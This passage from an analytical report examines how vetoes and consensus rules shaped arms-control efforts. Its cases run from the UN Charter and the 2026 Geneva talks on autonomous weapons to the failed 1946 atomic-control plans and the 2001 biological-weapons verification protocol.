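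Smaller states fought this rule at the San Francisco conference in 1945. Australia proposed removing the veto from peaceful settlement and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers had made clear that there would be no United Nations without the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the other delegates that voting against the veto would destroy it.

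The great powers defended their Security Council veto by arguing that they could not be expected to send troops to a war they had voted against, and that ordering force against one of them would start a world war. Both arguments are strong for military action but much weaker for admitting a new member or choosing a secretary-general, which a permanent member can also veto. Abolishing the veto would require the consent of every permanent member, because each must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. In 1946 the United States proposed lifting the veto for violations of atomic controls, and the Soviet Union refused.

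By the end of 2025, the Soviet Union and Russia had together cast roughly 150 vetoes, the United States about 90, Britain about 30, and France and China about 20 each. Counts differ slightly because some include votes on amendments. Many early Soviet vetoes kept new states out of the UN, and more than half of the American vetoes concerned Israel and its neighbours. Britain and France last cast a veto in 1989.

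These totals understate the veto's effect, since a permanent member can often get its way before anyone votes. *One Theme to Unite them all*, a conference draft by Scherzinger about how the Council reaches unanimity, finds that only 3 percent of resolutions failed between 1990 and 2020. In interviews, diplomats explained that the five permanent members often settle their red lines in private and then discuss the rest in public with the ten elected members. The five are more willing to give way on the wording of a resolution than on what it requires anyone to do. A state that puts a resolution to a vote knowing it will be vetoed usually wants to shame the vetoing state.

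### Consensus and entry into force

Most disarmament bodies work by consensus, which means a proposal passes if nobody formally objects, so even a weak state can stop it. The Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva with 65 members, agreed in 2009 to start work on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which is not a great power by any of the usual definitions, feared that such a treaty would lock in India's larger stocks and has blocked the talks since that year.

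Small states can also use the consensus rule to block great powers. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 governments, most of them members of the stricter 2008 convention, objected that it would make the newer weapons acceptable again, and the proposal failed.

The rule itself gives a great power no advantage over Pakistan or Norway, but a great power can more easily live with failure. If talks collapse, a government that already has the weapon loses little, while one that wants it banned doesn't get the ban. The side with less to lose can hold out longer, so the other side makes the concessions.

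A treaty can give states a second chance to block it after they have adopted the text. Negotiators decide when it will enter into force, and they have several ways of doing so:

- **A number of states.** The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed any 50 ratifications, so no single state could hold it up.
- **Named states.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union plus 40 others. The UN Charter itself needed all five permanent members. The nuclear test ban has a much longer list, which has kept it out of force.
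- **A share of the activity.** The main treaty on pollution from ships needed 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage between them.

A treaty can list states that must join before it takes effect, so that no member is bound while a dangerous rival remains free to gain an advantage. But each state on the list can then delay the treaty for everyone, including states willing to start without it. A threshold based on shares of the relevant activity lets negotiators require that the treaty cover most of that activity without making any one state's membership essential, unless that state's share is so large that the threshold can't be met without it.

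### Ways round a veto

In June 1950 the Security Council was able to recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. After the Soviet Union returned in August, the United States looked for a way to act that did not depend on a Soviet absence. That November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, when a veto keeps the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet in emergency session and recommend action, including armed force. Either nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the session, and the veto does not apply to the Council's vote on calling it.

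The Assembly used this power twice in the same week of November 1956. Britain and France had vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, and the Soviet Union had vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly told all three to withdraw. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary, but Britain and France left Egypt by the end of the year, and a UN peacekeeping force created by the Assembly took over from them.

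The votes were similar, so the legal procedure does not explain the difference. The United States refused to support the pound while British troops were in Egypt, but it had no comparable leverage over Moscow. The Assembly's recommendation worked when another great power was ready to enforce it. In March 2022, 141 states deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine in another emergency session, but Russia continued the war.

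In April 2022 the Assembly added a milder remedy, proposed by Liechtenstein. Its president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The vetoing state may speak first but does not have to attend, and the debate cannot overturn the veto.

| Way round | What states can do with it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
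| Emergency session of the Assembly | Recommend sanctions or force, and send peacekeepers if the host agrees | Oblige any government to take part |
| Debate after a veto | Make a refusal more embarrassing | Overturn it |
| Ordinary Assembly vote | Open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text | Bind a state that does not join |
| New negotiating forum | Write strict rules and bring them into force | Bind outsiders or take away their weapons |

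An ordinary vote can overcome a small group of objectors. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a consensus conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for exporting conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in 2014. Russia and China abstained, though China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty without ratifying it.

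### How the talks on autonomous weapons began

UN guidance cited by Jurist, a legal news service, defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. The definition covers a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank, but not a drone that a soldier steers into a tank. In 2013, campaigners began calling for a ban, and a UN human rights expert asked governments to stop developing such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

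Governments took autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the consensus rule had kept them from banning landmines in the 1990s. They had reason for optimism, because in 1995 the convention's members had banned blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. The convention is also flexible, since its members negotiate separate protocols on separate weapons and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

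Members agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The UN's *Final report* (2017) records that members set up a formal group of governmental experts at the end of 2016. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019. After that, the debate was mostly about the group's purpose.

The wording of the group's mandates changed slowly. In 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a code of conduct, and the mandate expressly left its form open.

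Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty went to the General Assembly, where they could show their numbers. The tallies for 2023 to 2025 are from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, a comparison of press coverage, reports the latest tally.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
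| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals barely changed, but the resolutions asked for more over time. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the latest called for negotiations. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 but no in 2025. Russia voted against the first three. India also voted against the first, and China and Israel abstained on it.

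These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. In August 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text, 66 of them members of the convention.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript. The women's peace organisation WILPF reports that Belgium had warned delegates that year against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Many supporters of a treaty thought the delegates went on to do this. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the final report heavily watered down. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

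### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 members hold a review conference every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, so supporters saw the seventh conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, as their best chance. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules. A coalition of 50, led by Ireland, had suggested 25 days of talks in 2027, ending in a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The conference chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed taking two years to produce a binding protocol.

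Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the 2026 talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had raised the same issue two years earlier. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if others restricted observers, so delegates met informally. They did so again in 2026. In an informal meeting, delegates can talk without an agreed agenda, but they still need consensus to decide anything.

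By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, on the Stop Killer Robots count that Jurist cites. Løvold describes how the text then shrank:

| Time | What the draft proposed | What supporters had given up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 | – |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law | Most of the new rules |
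| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumably a protocol | Certainty that all of it would bind |
| Later that night | The same, without the presumption | Any expectation of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

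Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Delegates accepted the last version before dawn. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Reactions varied with what people had hoped for. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, praised it as an achievement but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short.

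The loss of the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than news coverage made it seem, because governments have also written treaties under mandates to "elaborate" them. In 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian-sponsored mandate for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the Geneva text names only an instrument. Supporters had given up the protocol before Russia made its last objections.

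The new mandate is a small advance on the earlier ones. The group's task has gone from measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. At that pace, and with every step still requiring consensus, members could easily reach the next review conference, due in 2031, without a treaty.

### Was Russia alone?

Russia was the most obstructive state in Geneva. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia was filibustering in bad faith, while American delegates sought wording that everyone could accept. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which found no Russian reply in the newspaper's report. Russia's stated position was that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

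On the substance, though, Russia had company:

The United States wanted voluntary rules and proposed five more years of talks on them. It had its own plans for the technology, and the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

**Israel** also opposed negotiations on binding rules, arguing, like Russia and the United States, that existing law is enough. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names these three as the main arms producers opposed to a binding commitment.

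**China's** position is less clear. *The Guardian* listed it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. But China has long used a very narrow definition, under which a weapon is unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would leave China free to build nearly everything it is known to be developing.

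India has argued for years that a binding treaty would be premature. When it voted against the 2023 resolution, one reason it gave was that the subject belonged in the Geneva convention, where it has a veto.

Several American allies were also reluctant. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had resisted binding rules. In October, France and Germany had joined the Irish-led call for a strict mandate, but in November France asked for a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument". They may have been seeking wording that Russia and the United States could accept, or they may have welcomed the chance to retreat, and their public statements don't show which.

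Whether Russia's refusal was decisive depends on what it stopped, but it was probably decisive in blocking the text on the screen at two in the morning. That text promised nothing binding, the United States had been seeking a compromise, and Russia is the only state reported to have held out against it. If Russia had agreed, the mandate would very likely have contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions.

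Russia's refusal was almost certainly not decisive in preventing a mandate to write a binding protocol, because the United States and Israel also opposed the mandate and either could have blocked it. The American refusal wasn't decisive either, since Russia would still have said no.

Even if all 128 members had agreed to a protocol, reducing the use of autonomous weapons would have required them to define the weapons, find a way to check compliance and persuade governments at war to comply. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

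Under the convention, a protocol needs only 20 states to enter into force, and it would not have bound Russia unless Russia chose to join. Russia may still have spent a week blocking rules it could have ignored because doing so took only a few objections from the floor. Or it may have expected a protocol to do it some harm even if it stayed out, by marking the weapons as illegitimate or discouraging other countries from supplying parts. If so, Russia took stigma more seriously than many sceptics do. The five permanent members' joint statement against the nuclear ban treaty suggests a similar worry.

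### Whether to leave the forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to do it elsewhere. The case for leaving is that the new mandate requires consensus at every stage, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 just as they did in 2026. Meanwhile, any government that would rather do nothing can say that experts are working on the problem. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in the talks that banned cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told *The Guardian* that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. They could hold their own conference, as the landmine campaigners did, or use a vote in the General Assembly, as with the Arms Trade Treaty.

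Even a threat to leave might have helped. According to a Brazilian diplomat quoted by Politico, supporters of a treaty softened their demands on the last night because they feared going home empty-handed. They bargained as if the only alternative to a weak mandate was no mandate. If Russia had believed that about 100 states would start negotiating elsewhere the following spring, it would have had to choose between accepting a text it could influence and letting the others write one without it. A veto in a consensus body is only as strong as the other states' reluctance to leave that body, which was also the problem for the 32 states at The Hague in 1907.

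The obvious reply is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the states that matter. The United States, Russia and Israel would stay out, China might well do the same, and several American allies would probably hesitate. None of the seven states that led the push in Geneva is a major military power. The treaty would therefore resemble the nuclear ban, whose members had no warheads to give up, more than the landmine ban.

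The comparison with nuclear weapons is too pessimistic in one respect, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while dozens can build an armed drone and add software that picks its targets. Italy, Brazil and Germany all have arms industries, and each backed a negotiating mandate in October, so a treaty they joined would restrain some potential producers. As the technology spreads, middle-sized states control a larger share of it, and any treaty depends less on the great powers.

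But the spread of the technology also makes compliance harder to check. An autonomous drone can be physically identical to one that waits for a human to approve each strike, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but to learn how a drone chooses its targets, they would have to examine its code, which few armies would show to a potential enemy.

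The countries most at risk would also find it hardest to join a treaty among willing countries. Ukraine told the conference that it supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. But Russia jams the radio links between Ukraine's drones and their pilots, which gives an advantage to drones that can finish an attack without a link. If Ukraine joined a strict ban and Russia stayed out, Ukraine would have to give up that advantage while Russia kept it. Fear of a similar disadvantage drove Russia's neighbours out of the landmine treaty. Ukraine might accept a treaty that regulated such drones, but it would probably refuse one that banned them.

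These objections are strongest against a treaty that tries to eliminate autonomous weapons, and weaker against narrower rules, such as a ban on weapons designed to target people rather than vehicles or buildings. An army gives up less by accepting such a rule, so states that join have less to fear from those that don't. Stigma against these weapons is also easier to build, because the rule is close to what most people already believe about killing. The convention's ban on blinding lasers was similarly narrow. A narrow treaty could start outside the convention and still attract some of the states that stayed silent in Geneva.

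Supporters could keep working in the expert group until 2028 while preparing a text for the General Assembly, as the Arms Trade Treaty's supporters were able to do when consensus failed. But this could divide a small number of diplomats between two sets of talks, and cautious governments could use each as an excuse to wait for the other. The United States said that President Trump and President Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the conference. If they ever agreed on a rule, Russia could still block it in Geneva but could not stop the United States and China from following it.

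## Did one refusal decide the outcome on atomic energy and biological weapons?

Russia's objections in Geneva are too recent for anyone to know what harm they will do. Older cases are easier to judge because historians can compare what negotiators said in public with what their governments wrote in private. Several governments had objections in 1946, when efforts to control the atomic bomb failed, and in 2001, when efforts to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons failed. People often blame the first failure on the Soviet Union and the second on the United States, and both countries did refuse to agree.

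### Plans to control the atomic bomb

International control of atomic energy was proposed before the first bomb was built. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. He warned that there would otherwise be an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these early plans, report that Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking it had gone well, but its main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

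Interest grew after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. At a conference in Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month. Its members were the 11 states then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

The American government asked a small group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, what it should propose for the international control of atomic energy. Their answer, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, argued that inspections alone would not work, because if states ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with the product. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, so that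 any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

The authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the scheme collapsed, no state could seize all of them. States could run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. The experts wrongly believed that such treatment was possible.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the report considerably before presenting it on June 14, 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a different plan.

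| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | States share information in stages | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet uranium | A treaty banning the bomb |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, with no date | Given up at the end, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns them | The authority owns them, but private firms do much of the mining and refining | States keep them |
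| Punishment | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Set by each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

### Who had to go first

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. If the Americans had then abandoned the plan, they would still have had their arsenal and would have known more about potential Soviet targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped the process early with little loss to itself.

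Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault. The United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspections, while a Soviet bomb project could have continued in secret. American engineers would still have known how to build more bombs, so the country would have been less exposed than it feared, but no president was likely to persuade the Senate with that argument.

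It was hard to find a fair order for the steps because the two sides had such different things to give up. A government can rebuild a bomb it has destroyed, but it can't regain secrecy once a rival knows where its mines are. One possible compromise was to let a later stage begin before an earlier one was complete, as in a plan the State Department had drafted in December 1945. But Secretary of State James Byrnes left out key passages on stages when he presented the plan in Moscow. This annoyed Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

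### The argument over the veto

Baruch spent much of the summer attacking the Security Council veto, which he thought would let a guilty great power escape punishment. Critics including Wallace, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant, because only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty and started building bombs. The other states would not need the Council's permission to fight, and if they were unwilling to fight, removing the veto would not change their minds.

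The critics were right about enforcement, but the veto mattered to the Soviet Union for another reason. The United States and its friends had a majority in the UN, and the physicist D.V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to run any control agency in practice. Without a veto, that majority could have declared the Soviet Union a violator and provided a legal justification for war against it. Dropping Baruch's clause would have removed this worry, but the plan would still have required inspectors, whom Stalin also opposed. Baruch had in any case told the American public so often how important the veto issue was that he had little room to compromise.

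On December 30, 1946, the commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none. Britain, France and China voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments took the abstentions as an effective veto, since the plan still had to pass the Security Council. On June 22, 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work, which nine of the 11 members had supported. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan anyway that November, by 40 votes to 6, but none of these votes affected the American or Soviet bomb programme.

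### Was Stalin's refusal enough?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Much of their evidence is about the weakness of American support. They find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch's team thought its plan was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a more generous one. Some officials hoped the public would blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

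American leaders also expected to stay ahead for a long time. In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb after five. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, usually estimated 20 years. He thought the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium, and he kept that effort secret, so few people could challenge his estimate. Even so, it should have looked doubtful, because the Soviet Union's output in a single year was worth roughly 14 times what the whole American project had cost, as Zaidi and Dafoe note.

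A government that expects a 20-year monopoly has little reason to give it up. The American armed forces also wanted the bomb because they were shrinking quickly and could not have defended western Europe without it. Public support for international control fell after newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets.

The case against Stalin is at least as strong. He made Soviet atomic policy personally and, after Hiroshima, committed the country fully to building a bomb. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he firmly opposed letting in foreign inspectors, which every serious American plan required. So even if Truman had badly wanted international control and offered to give up the bombs early, Stalin would probably have refused or cheated. On this view, his refusal was enough to defeat the plan, however half-hearted the Americans were.

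The two accounts are compatible. Stalin's refusal could have been enough to cause failure without being decisive, because American reluctance might have caused it anyway. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan, it would have passed the commission and the Council, but it would still have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Republicans, who were generally less supportive of international control, won the Senate in November 1946. Even after ratification, the United States could have stopped carrying out the plan once it had surveyed Soviet uranium.

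The two refusals may not have been independent. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin refused mainly because he expected Truman to keep the bomb, a believable American offer might have changed his mind, and the American attitude would be the deeper cause. If he wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, no offer would have helped. Most of what historians know about Stalin supports the second reading, but Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American one.

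They also doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. They think only drastic changes might have saved it, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of roughly equal strength.

The Soviet Union was the only great power that openly refused the plan, but neither it nor the United States would accept a deal that was acceptable to the other. No other group of states went ahead with international control. The ten that voted yes could in principle have put their own uranium under a common authority, but this would have achieved little unless the United States gave up its bombs while the Soviet Union was building some. Nine days after voting for the plan, the British government secretly decided to build a bomb, though that may mean only that it too thought the talks were finished.

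The danger grew quickly. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in the world in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### The ban on biological weapons

Biological weapons seemed a much happier example. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers had concluded that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, which are slow to act and hard to control. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

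Negotiations then moved quickly. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, so each of those three had a formal veto over its entry into force. All three ratified, and the convention took effect in March 1975.

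France and China did not join the Biological Weapons Convention until 1984. France objected that the treaty had no means of verification, but banned biological weapons in its own law in 1972. China complained that the treaty left out chemical weapons. Sears codes this case as great-power agreement, although China, which he lists as a great power, had not joined by the end of his case study. If France and China both count as great powers, two great powers refused and the other states went ahead without them.

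The states that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention did much less harm than one of its founders. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union built most of its biological weapons programme after signing the ban. Within about two years, its leadership had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on the weapons alongside the army's laboratories. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and some estimates exceed 60,000. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one factory in Kazakhstan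 could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of being ordered to start.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials publicly questioned that story in 1980, but they had no way to send inspectors. Western governments grasped the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work at Sverdlovsk had been military. That year Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories. The experts saw several civilian sites, but the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s before they could enter the main military ones.

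The Soviet government alone therefore prolonged and increased the danger from biological weapons while a treaty banning them was in force. This materially hindered efforts to reduce the threat, and it fits the view that one power's bad faith is enough to block collective action.

The Soviet biological weapons program did not make the other powers give up their own restraint. The United States did not resume making biological weapons after Sverdlovsk, or after the defector's account ten years later. Fear of a Soviet advantage was small because the United States could deter an anthrax attack with its thousands of nuclear warheads. Soviet rivals without nuclear weapons might have reacted differently, but many of them were American allies and could rely on American weapons.

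It is hard to say what would have happened if the Soviet Union had openly refused in 1972. The convention could not have taken effect under its own terms, but the United States would probably have kept to Nixon's decision, which did not depend on a treaty. The Soviet programme might have been about as large anyway. The biggest loss would have been the convention's effect on other countries. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports on the convention's meetings, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over the past half-century. If that is right, the danger from other countries fell even as the danger from the Soviet Union rose.

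### Seven years of work on inspections

After the Soviet revelations and the discovery that Iraq had also made biological weapons, many governments wanted to add inspections to the convention. The United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it did not think anyone could verify the ban. The Clinton administration argued that even imperfect inspections might deter cheats, and in 1994 the convention's members set up a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. It worked by consensus and met 24 times.

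In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, produced a 218-page compromise text. Under this protocol, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, officials would visit some of them, and a member could ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. Its supporters wanted to make any government considering cheating less sure it could hide, though they did not expect to catch every violation.

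On July 25, 2001, the American delegate told the group that the United States would not support the text "even with changes". Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave several reasons:

- **Inspectors would miss cheats.** Chemical weapons need a limited number of recognisable factories, but thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of American sites alone could be relevant to biological weapons. No list would stay accurate for long.
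- **They would look in the wrong places.** Most visits would go to the countries with the most biotechnology, which were the least likely to be cheating.
- **They might learn too much.** The United States had the largest biological defence programme of any country in the talks and a big drug industry, and both had secrets to protect.
- **Some states wanted something else.** They hoped to use the protocol to abolish export controls on biological equipment.
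- **The Senate might not ratify it.** The text lacked protections that the American delegation had said it would need.

The number of sites is a serious problem for inspection. If 10,000 sites could make a weapon and inspectors visited 100 of them a year at random, each site could expect a visit about once a century. But investigations after a suspicious event don't depend on chance, and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have justified one. Australia made a similar argument when it replied to the Americans that no system could be certain but the protocol would make cheating harder.

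The worry about secrets was probably sincere. In September 2001 American newspapers reported that the government had been running secret defensive projects, including one to build a model of a germ bomb. Foreign inspectors might well have taken this for a violation, and some American experts thought it came close to being one. The United States faced the same choice between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe for rival armies.

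Americans disagreed about the protocol. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger), an Arms Control Association report, records that a government review had found 37 problems with the text. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in that administration, said it would have "embraced" the protocol. Two weeks before the rejection, Mahley gave the government's testimony at a House hearing (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). At the same hearing, James Leonard, who had helped to negotiate the 1972 convention, argued that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make the country safer.

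### Would the protocol have passed without the American refusal?

An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Kenneth Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation until that February, thought this was badly misleading. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks had already reached an impasse, because several states wanted changes that would have weakened the convention itself:

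| State | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Russia | Amounts of germs below which a laboratory would count as innocent, and no investigation of suspicious outbreaks |
| China | No investigation of suspicious outbreaks, and an end to export controls it called discriminatory |
| Iran | Binding rules on exports that would limit a supplier's right to refuse |
| Pakistan | A right to turn away investigators on grounds of national security |
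| India | Compulsory consultations before any investigation, and common export rules |

Russia's demands are the most striking, because it had inherited the Soviet biological weapons programme. The convention judges a laboratory largely by its purpose. If small quantities were automatically considered innocent, a weapons laboratory could stay below the limit and grow more germs when it needed them. Investigations of suspicious outbreaks were the part of the protocol best suited to another case like Sverdlovsk, and Russian delegates had gone back to blaming that outbreak on contaminated meat.

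Ward had an interest in clearing the United States of blame, but much of his evidence comes from documents written before the American decision. On May 4, 2001, a group including China, Iran and Pakistan complained of "wide differences" and asked to return to the older, much-disputed draft.

By July the mood had improved. Brazil, speaking for 35 countries, said that Tóth's text was a good enough basis to finish the work. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, counted about 50 states that accepted it as a basis, nearly all those taking part. Even Iran was ready to discuss it. But some diplomats suspected that states were rushing to praise the text because they knew the Americans were about to block it. States that accepted the text as a basis could also still reject the final version, so Rissanen's count does not show that all of them would have signed.

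The history of other treaties gives some reason to think the protocol might have succeeded with strong American support. As Ward acknowledges, the chairs of the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear tests had also broken a deadlock by writing a compromise text, and China and others had then won concessions before accepting it. When India still blocked the test ban in 1996, the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly. If Iran or Pakistan had been the last to object to the protocol, its supporters could have done the same.

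Proceeding without Russia would have been less useful. A protocol that Russia rejected, or accepted only after removing investigations of outbreaks, could have done little about the programme that worried other states most. The American refusal was almost certainly decisive in ending the talks that July. Without that refusal, a weak protocol might have passed, but a strong one that also bound Russia seems unlikely.

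### Why the others did not go ahead

The other 50 or so states could legally have signed an agreement among themselves. In the same week as the American announcement, governments meeting in Bonn agreed to carry on with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change without the United States. But the delegates in Geneva decided within two weeks not to "do a Kyoto". Rissanen reports that many thought a protocol meaningless without the country that had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would have left a group of friendly countries inspecting one another.

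Tóth asked about 30 delegations what they wanted to do. Most still supported his text and were ready to negotiate if the United States took part. Without the United States, they thought carrying on might do more harm than good.

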